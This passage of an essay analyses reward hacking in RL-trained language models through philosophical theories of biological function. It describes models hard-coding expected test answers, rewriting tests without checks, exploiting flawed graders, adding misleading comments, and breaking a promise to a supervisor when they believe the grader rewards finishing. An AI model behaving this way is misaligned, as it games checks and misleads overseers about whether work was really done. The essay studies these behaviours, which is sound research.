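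Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in all their training after pretraining, not only in RL. A bigger problem for the question of reworking is that R1-Zero was not trained from V3. Both were trained from the same pretrained network, which the benchmark did not test. If that network would have cheated in 10% of runs, V3's fine-tuning suppressed most of the cheating and RL added little. If it would have cheated in 0.5%, RL accounts for nearly all of R1-Zero's rate. Biologists comparing two living species without fossils likewise can't tell which one changed.

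RL also doesn't always increase cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* compares ordinary coding RL with RL that rewarded hacking, in two models. On one set of tasks with contradictory tests, the models' hacking rates were 0.5% and 6.4% after ordinary RL, and 52% and 13% after RL that rewarded hacking. On another set, both models hacked less after ordinary RL than before it. The effect of RL on cheating evidently depends on which attempts earn reward.

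### When two behaviours are the same trait

Whether RL kept an old cheat or built a new one depends on what counts as the same cheat. Schwartz acknowledges a similar problem with organs. Biologists can describe some evolutionary changes either as modifying a structure X, which then has the function, or as adding a structure Y, which has the function while X stays unchanged. Schwartz expects such cases to be uncommon, because it is almost always clear whether a change affects, for example, a feather or some other part of the body. A model's behaviours have no such obvious boundaries, so the ambiguity may be common in models.

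Reinforcement learning affects the rewritten tests, but its effect can be interpreted in two ways. One is that the models inherited a habit of rewriting tests from pretraining, and reward modified this habit by removing the checks. The inherited habit then acquired the function of making programs pass. The other is that the inherited habit died out because it brought no reward, while reward favoured a different habit of printing a success message. If so, the inherited habit acquired no function.

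The simplest way to decide whether reinforcement learning has changed a cheat is to compare outputs, but the answer depends on how finely we sort them. "Rewrites the tests" covers both versions of the cheat, while "writes a test without checks" covers only the later one. Similarly, the cheats that Khalifa and colleagues observed, which changed either the target or the test, can be counted as one trait or two. The keyword experiment shows that even identical outputs can hide a change. When Prime Intellect rewarded "Tuesday", the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and the share containing "seven" by 12, because the model had started writing more adventurous stories in which a weekday could appear. Rewarding "copper" changed almost nothing else, since a forest story can easily include a copper key.

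Godfrey-Smith's definition of function suggests sorting behaviours by the property that made earlier instances succeed. In Wu and Tang's runs, tests without checks succeeded and most tests with checks did not, so the relevant trait is writing a test without checks. "Rewrites the tests" is too broad because it covers both the versions that reward favoured and those it eliminated.

A disposition also includes when a model uses a behaviour, and RL can change this while the behaviour stays the same. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a model to solve arithmetic puzzles both forwards and backwards. Before RL, it chose between the two methods at random. RL taught it to match the method to the puzzle, and its accuracy rose to at least 95%. They saw no new methods emerge. A model that already special-cased, and learned to do so only when it could see the tests,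 would have changed in the same way.

RL may also combine existing skills into new ones. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that when a model already had the component skills, RL taught it to combine them in ways that the earlier model did not match even with hundreds of attempts per problem. When fine-tuning had already taught the combinations, RL only made them more frequent. An elaborate exploit, such as finding and overwriting the right line of a test file, could develop this way, with each step learned in pretraining and the combination learned in RL.

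### Mechanism and descent

Two behaviours might count as the same trait if the same internal machinery produces them. The most detailed evidence of this kind concerns models that abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, as in "I think the answer is B." *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) traced this to a few attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. In three of the five models examined, resetting eight heads undid 69–92% of the changed answers, whereas resetting random heads undid at most 8%.

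These heads already existed after pretraining. When Gupta and colleagues copied some of the pretrained weights for these heads into a fully trained model, the model followed hints about as often as before, so the difference made by later training was not in those weights. The final RL stage still strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two model families, Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the versions from just before and just after RL. With one kind of hint, this moved each version 61–73% of the way towards the other.

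This supports the idea that RL often adjusts machinery the model already has, as does the finding in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) that RL preserved more of a model's original circuitry than supervised fine-tuning did. But looking inside the model doesn't remove the ambiguity Schwartz describes. We could say that RL modified the hint-following circuit, or that it left the circuit's main heads alone and changed other parts that feed into them. Also, following a wrong hint presumably earned no reward, so the strengthening may have been a side effect of learning something else.

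Wu and Tang also identified a direction in their models' internal activity that corresponds to taking shortcuts. RL barely changed this direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.99), though cheating rollouts scored higher along it. The direction was just as stable in models trained without access to the tests, which didn't learn to cheat, so its stability can't show whether RL reworked the cheating.

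The remaining possibility is descent, which selected-effect accounts already depend on because they explain a trait by what earlier instances of it did. Descent through the weights alone would include too much, since every behaviour after RL comes from the weights that existed before it. The descent has to run through the behaviour. Tests without checks descend from tests with checks if reinforcing the earlier kind made the later kind more likely. If both kinds were present when RL began, they are separate lines and one replaced the other. The published behaviour can look identical in both cases, which differ only in their history.

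Descent seems the best criterion for questions of function, provided that we sort behaviours by the differences that affected reward. Similar mechanisms are then evidence of descent, much as similar bones are evidence that flippers evolved from legs.

### What the results fit

| Result | Best description | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding in Deng and colleagues' runs | Spread from rarity | Whether the hard-coding also became more elaborate |
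| Prime Intellect's rare words | Spread from rarity, with changes to the stories around "Tuesday" | Whether real cheats behave like planted words |
| Lyu and colleagues' later takeovers | One existing trick replacing another | Whether tricks that nobody planted would do the same |
| Wu and Tang's rewritten tests | Modification, or spread of a rare variant | Whether tests without checks existed at the start |
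| V3 and R1-Zero | Unclear | How often the pretrained network cheats |

None of these results is a clear case of RL merely maintaining a disposition. "Whisper" comes closest, because it was in 84% of stories before RL, but the published figures show only that it began above half. The lack of clear cases may reflect the choice of experiments more than the effects of RL. Researchers who study reward hacking look for settings where it increases sharply, and a model that cheats at the same high rate before and after training is a less interesting result.

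### What checkpoints could show

Checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, could settle many of these cases. Wu and Tang's runs produced 256 rollouts per step, so the first ten steps contain 2,560. If 0.1% of those had tests without checks, the logs should contain two or three. A steady rise from those few would support the view that reinforcement learning spread a form of cheating that was already present but rare. If the tests instead lost their checks gradually, with each version becoming common before the next appeared, it would be more accurate to say that reinforcement learning modified the cheating.

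To detect rarer variants, researchers would have to sample the starting checkpoint much more heavily, and a variant that never appeared in thousands of attempts could still be present. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) makes the same point about reasoning, and treats success over many attempts as only one measure of what a pretrained model can already do.

Counting how often a model cheats can't show whether reward is maintaining a cheat that is already common. To test this, researchers could start several training runs from the same checkpoint. One would continue to reward the cheat, and another would assign rewards at random, so that the weights kept changing but no behaviour had an advantage. If the cheat faded only under random rewards, reward had been maintaining it, even though its rate had never risen. Reward was not preserving the cheat if it lasted equally well in both runs.

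Researchers could also begin RL at different points in pretraining. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) did this with mathematics. RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint improved success both on a single attempt and within 32 attempts, whereas RL after fine-tuning improved single-attempt success but reduced success within 32 attempts. A similar experiment with an exploitable grader would show how much pretraining a model needs before RL can make it cheat, and whether models that start RL later cheat in different ways. Researchers could then swap attention patterns between checkpoints from before and after the takeover, as Gupta and colleagues did for hints, to test how much of the later cheating depends on mechanisms that RL changed.

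## Which effect would be the function

If reward gives special-casing a function, the obvious candidate is passing the visible tests. But a special-casing program also continues the prompt with plausible text, obtains reward, and makes the task look solved to anyone who sees only the test report. These effects nearly always occur together in an ordinary training run. They also have different histories, because pretraining favoured plausible text and RL favoured reward.

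### Selection of and selection for

In 1984, the philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's toy to distinguish selection *of* from selection *for*. The toy has several levels, separated by layers with holes that get smaller towards the bottom. Balls of different sizes start at the top, and when a child shakes the toy, only the smallest reach the bottom. These are also the only green balls. Luque (2016) explains in *From Toys to Games* that there was selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness, because the balls fell through due to their size. A small red ball would also have reached the bottom, while a large green one would have stayed at the top.

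On selected-effect accounts, functions depend on what there was selection for. Suppose every special-casing program in a run uses `if` statements. Reward then makes programs with `if` statements more common. But if a table of the same answers would have earned the same reward, there was selection for returning the expected answers and only selection of `if` statements, which were a by-product. Appearing to have solved the task is often also a by-product, because the result of an automatic check doesn't depend on how the code looks to a person.

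### The frog's flies and pellets

A frog snaps at any small, dark thing that moves past it in the right way. It can't tell a fly from a pellet, but where frogs evolved, enough of these things were flies for snapping to provide food. Selection may therefore have favoured the response because it caught small dark things, because it caught flies, or because it obtained food.

Many philosophers have tried to settle this with Sober's distinction, arguing that the response is for obtaining food because frogs would have evolved to catch something else if flies had not been food. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, objects that Sober's toy separates a cause from something that was not a cause, whereas all the candidates in the frog's case were causes. Frogs could not have detected flies that cast no dark moving shadow, and would have gained nothing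 from flies without nutrients. The argument also relies on what frogs with different visual systems would have evolved to catch. That might depend on whether the alternative prey was poisonous or too fast, which seems irrelevant to what actual frogs are doing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two sources of this indeterminacy. One is that properties can coincide, as when a fly is also a small dark moving thing. The other is that effects can form a chain. In one example, a changed form of haemoglobin increased antelopes' oxygen uptake, which let them move to higher ground, where they found richer pasture and so survived better. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects. Special-casing has both problems. The task looks solved when the tests pass, so those two properties coincide. Returning the known answers also leads to passing the tests, which leads to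 reward.

One reply is that the links in a chain of effects don't compete, because they are descriptions at different levels, like "red" and "coloured". Artiga answers that nothing can be red without being coloured, whereas a polar bear's coat could be warm without helping the bear to survive. Similarly, a program could pass without obtaining reward, for example if the trainer gave zero to every program above a certain length. Even so, a chain is less of a problem for functions than for representations. A heart supplies the body with oxygen by pumping blood, and we don't have to choose which of these is its function.

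"Obtaining reward" is a poor description of special-casing's function. Every behaviour that RL favours would have that function, including honest prime counting, just as every trait that natural selection favours would have the function of increasing fitness. "Passing the visible tests" is more informative, because that is how special-casing obtains the reward.

Two theories of what the frog represents suggest different ways to choose the function. According to Neander, the frog represents what its visual system responds to, which is something small, dark and moving. Millikan says it represents food, because food has to be there if snapping is to feed the frog. Special-casing responds to the tests in the prompt and can't respond to the reward, which arrives only after the program is finished. An approach like Neander's therefore favours passing the tests as the function. An approach like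 Millikan's favours getting the reward, since passing the tests without reward would not have spread the habit.

### Combining two histories

There are three main ways to combine what pretraining and RL favoured. The function acquired in RL may replace the one acquired in pretraining, both may remain, or pretraining may explain the form of the behaviour and RL may explain its frequency.

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) argues that a model's task depends on which effects stabilised its dispositions. Pretraining stabilises a disposition to produce probable text. Fine-tuning on human ratings can stabilise a disposition to give true answers, a conclusion close to that of *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków while most people keep writing "Warsaw". A model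 that answers "Warsaw" then predicts the text correctly but gets the capital wrong.

The same conflict can arise with special-casing. Suppose a much-copied forum post gives the number of primes up to 100 as 26, and a model repeats the mistake in its program's list of known answers. The program is a good continuation of that kind of text, but it fails the third test. This is a malfunction if passing tests has replaced the earlier function, but if both functions remain, the program performs the earlier one and fails at the newer one.

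Philosophers who write about representations differ on whether later training adds to what pretraining established or replaces it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that fine-tuning can select internal states for their contribution to truthfulness, and that truth then becomes part of their standard of correctness. This wording leaves room for an older standard. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) seems closer to replacement. It argues that a pretrained model's internal features represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together), and that fine-tuning redirects these features towards representing human beliefs, which reach the model through text and people's annotations of its outputs.

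This reasoning applies only partly to dispositions. Later selection can matter as much to a disposition as to a representation. But a representation needs fairly definite content, since otherwise we couldn't say when it was wrong, which is a reason to think new content replaces the old. A trait can have several functions at once. Feathers, for example, both insulate a bird and help it fly. So a disposition can gain a function without losing one.

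The disposition would also be redirected toward something different. Annotators tend to reward answers that agree with what people believe, whereas a test program rewards any code that passes, even if everyone who read it would call it wrong. Redirection also requires that the later training acted on the disposition, and the survival of special-casing through RL doesn't by itself show that it did.

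Sober has another example of the division between form and frequency, which Luque retells. A class admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read that well, while help from Sam's father explains how Sam learned. Similarly, pretraining explains how the model came to write a program that returns 4, 8 and 25, and reward explains why 60% of its attempts are like that.

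The botanist Hugo de Vries wrote in 1904 that natural selection "cannot explain the arrival of the fittest". Luque contrasts this view with the view that selection is also creative, and argues that selection need not even be a filter. In Luque's example, each blue ball makes two copies of itself per generation and each red ball makes one. After seven generations there are 547 blue balls and 53 red ones, although no ball has disappeared. This shows that selection can work without elimination, but not that it creates new forms, because the copies are exact.

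The history of the three-line cheat is best described by saying that pretraining explains its form and RL explains its frequency. This description is compatible with the other two options because it leaves open whether explaining a behaviour's form is enough to give it a function. On Griffiths's definition, the habit should lose the function of predicting text during a long RL run that no longer scores predictions. On Sterelny and Griffiths's, it could keep both functions if both effects help to explain why it still exists. The division between form and frequency is less clear where RL changes the form, as it may have done when the checks disappeared from Wu and Tang's rewritten tests.

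### Learning what a flawed grader accepts

A model may learn to predict a grader's verdict before it starts exploiting the grader often. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems graded by an incomplete set of tests that three known exploits could fool. The model saw neither the tests nor a description of the exploits. At successive checkpoints, the experimenters showed the model the same finished programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited grader would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the task. Two other models scored the answers.

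| Development | Approximate training step |
|---|---|
| Judges whether a program solves the task | 27 |
| Predicts whether the grader will accept it | 47 |
| Explains how a program could exploit the grader | 103 |
| Cheats in at least 25% of attempts at two successive checks | 164 |

The combined score, which the paper calls PRIME, also predicted later cheating better than the current cheating rate alone did. Checkpoints with high scores that cheated in under 5% of attempts were cheating in 37% twenty steps later, while checkpoints with low scores that already cheated in 15–30% of attempts reached only 25%. When shown a fixed set of cheats, the model defended 82% of them as correct at step 40. At step 200, it defended 14% and acknowledged that 74% were wrong. So the later cheating was probably not just a result of misunderstanding the tasks.

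The questions mention a limited grader, so good answers show what the model can work out when asked, but not that it makes the same prediction while writing a program. An intervention provides some evidence that it does. When the experimenters removed the internal directions associated with the three abilities, cheating fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding without a grader barely changed. But the model also produced more ordinary failures and fewer partly correct programs that passed the incomplete tests.

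At about step 180, when the model cheated in 40% of attempts, Beigi and colleagues copied it and continued training under different rewards. With two of the three exploits blocked, the remaining one made up 85–91% of the cheats. With complete tests, cheating fell to 6% within 20 steps, though the PRIME score hardly moved. When the flawed tests came back 60 steps later, cheating returned to 25% in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 the first time. The model could evidently still recognise exploits after it had almost lost the disposition to use them.

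Another copy received random rewards, which is similar to the maintenance experiment described above. Its cheating rate was 4–7%, whereas under the flawed tests the rate rose to about 65%. This suggests that the habit's persistence depended on reward, although random updates may also have damaged the model's ability to write working exploits.

These results fit a flexible tendency to satisfy the grader better than a fixed tendency to use one trick. They can't show whether the function would be passing tests or obtaining reward, because the reward was the fraction of tests passed. Each copy also kept learning, so its later behaviour partly reflects what the new rewards selected.

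### Beliefs about what earns reward

Experimenters can separate reward from what usually accompanies it, without further RL, by changing what a model believes about the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained two copies of a checkpoint on synthetic documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain behaviour while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite, and the other learned the reverse.

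Using a single belief would have made the results harder to interpret. If a model learns that graders like a certain coding style and then uses it more, it may have inferred that users like the style too, or the documents may just have primed it to use the style. If the model instead believes that graders and users want opposite things, it has to choose between them.

In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish the task without it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when, according to the documents, the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. On coding style, the influence of the grader's preferences also tended to grow during RL, while the relative influence of other authorities changed comparatively little. The grader's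 growing influence therefore wasn't just a result of later checkpoints absorbing every kind of document better.

So behaviour can depend on a belief about reward, which makes "obtaining reward" more than a label for whatever training reinforced. But special-casing need not depend on such a belief. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, Højmark and colleagues note that a model may cheat from a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about reward at all. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* lists hard-coding test cases among the "kludges", patterns that pursue effects which happened to bring success in training. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, adds that focusing only on reward misses similar motivations that are at least as plausible.

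It is also unclear what happens when no grader is present. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that a tendency to please the grader might not carry over to deployments that have no clear grader. A habit tied to visible tests could persist in those deployments if users supply tests.

### Four test cases for special-casing

Suppose a trained model special-cases the prime-counting task in 60% of its attempts, and experimenters want to know which effect the habit now depends on. They run four variations with the weights frozen, except when they need to train the model on documents to change its beliefs about the grader.

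In the first case, the model believes the grader ignores the visible tests and runs only a much larger set of other tests, so passing the visible ones earns nothing. In the second, it believes the grader runs no tests and gives full reward to any program containing the word "verified". In the third, the scoring is as usual, but the prompt says a colleague will read the code. In the fourth, the prompt places the task in a file full of carefully written functions that don't cheat, so a cheat is an unlikely continuation. The table shows the behaviour to expect if the habit depends on only one effect.

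| Variation | Plausible text | Passing visible tests | Obtaining reward | Looking solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing earns nothing | Special-cases | Special-cases | Tries to count primes | Special-cases |
| Reward without tests | Special-cases | Special-cases | Adds "verified" and has no need to special-case | Special-cases |
| A colleague reads the code | Special-cases | Special-cases | Special-cases | Disguises the known answers |
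| Honest surroundings | Tries to count primes | Special-cases | Special-cases | Special-cases |

We would expect open special-casing in every variation only if the disposition depends on passing the visible tests. Real results would probably be mixed. For example, the rate of special-casing might fall from 60% to 35% when passing earns nothing. Each variation also needs a control, because any change to the prompt affects what the model is likely to write. The control prompt for the third variation could say that the colleague will file the code without reading it.

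The experimenters should count every program that special-cases, whether or not it passes. Khalifa and colleagues count only cheats that pass, because they want to know how a model obtained its reward. Here, that would leave out a program that special-cases but fails because it returns 26 instead of 25.

### What the training records can add

The four variations show what causes special-casing now, but its function depends on past causes. Watching a frog snap at pellets tells us what triggers the response, but not that selection favoured the response for catching pellets. A model that keeps special-casing when passing earns nothing may have acquired the habit because passing used to earn reward. Another model might give the same four results because its developers fine-tuned it on examples of special-casing and never used RL. Even a strong dependence on beliefs about reward could come partly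 from documents about AI systems that pursue reward.

To find out what RL selected for, researchers can apply Sober's test directly by altering logged rollouts and rescoring them with the original grader. If they change 25 to 26 in an old cheat, it fails and earns no reward, but if they only delete a comment that calls the code a general prime counter, it still passes and earns full reward. Reward therefore selected for the right answers. If misleading comments also spread, there was selection of them but not for them.

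Passing and reward are harder to separate, but they can diverge when the grader is faulty. Suppose that, of 1,000 special-casing programs in a log, 950 passed and earned reward, 30 passed but got zero because the grader crashed, and 20 returned a wrong answer but earned reward because the grader counted a timeout as a pass. GRPO uses only the score, so the 30 did nothing to spread the habit, while the 20 could help to spread it. But 950 of the 970 rewarded programs, about 98%, earned their reward by passing. A good explanation of the habit's spread therefore includes both effects, since the programs usually obtained reward by passing.

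The same method would show whether cheating had been reinforced partly because it made the program look like a real solution. If a second model had also rated how convincing the code looked, deleting the misleading comment might lower the score. In that case, reward would have selected for the comment because of how it made the program look.
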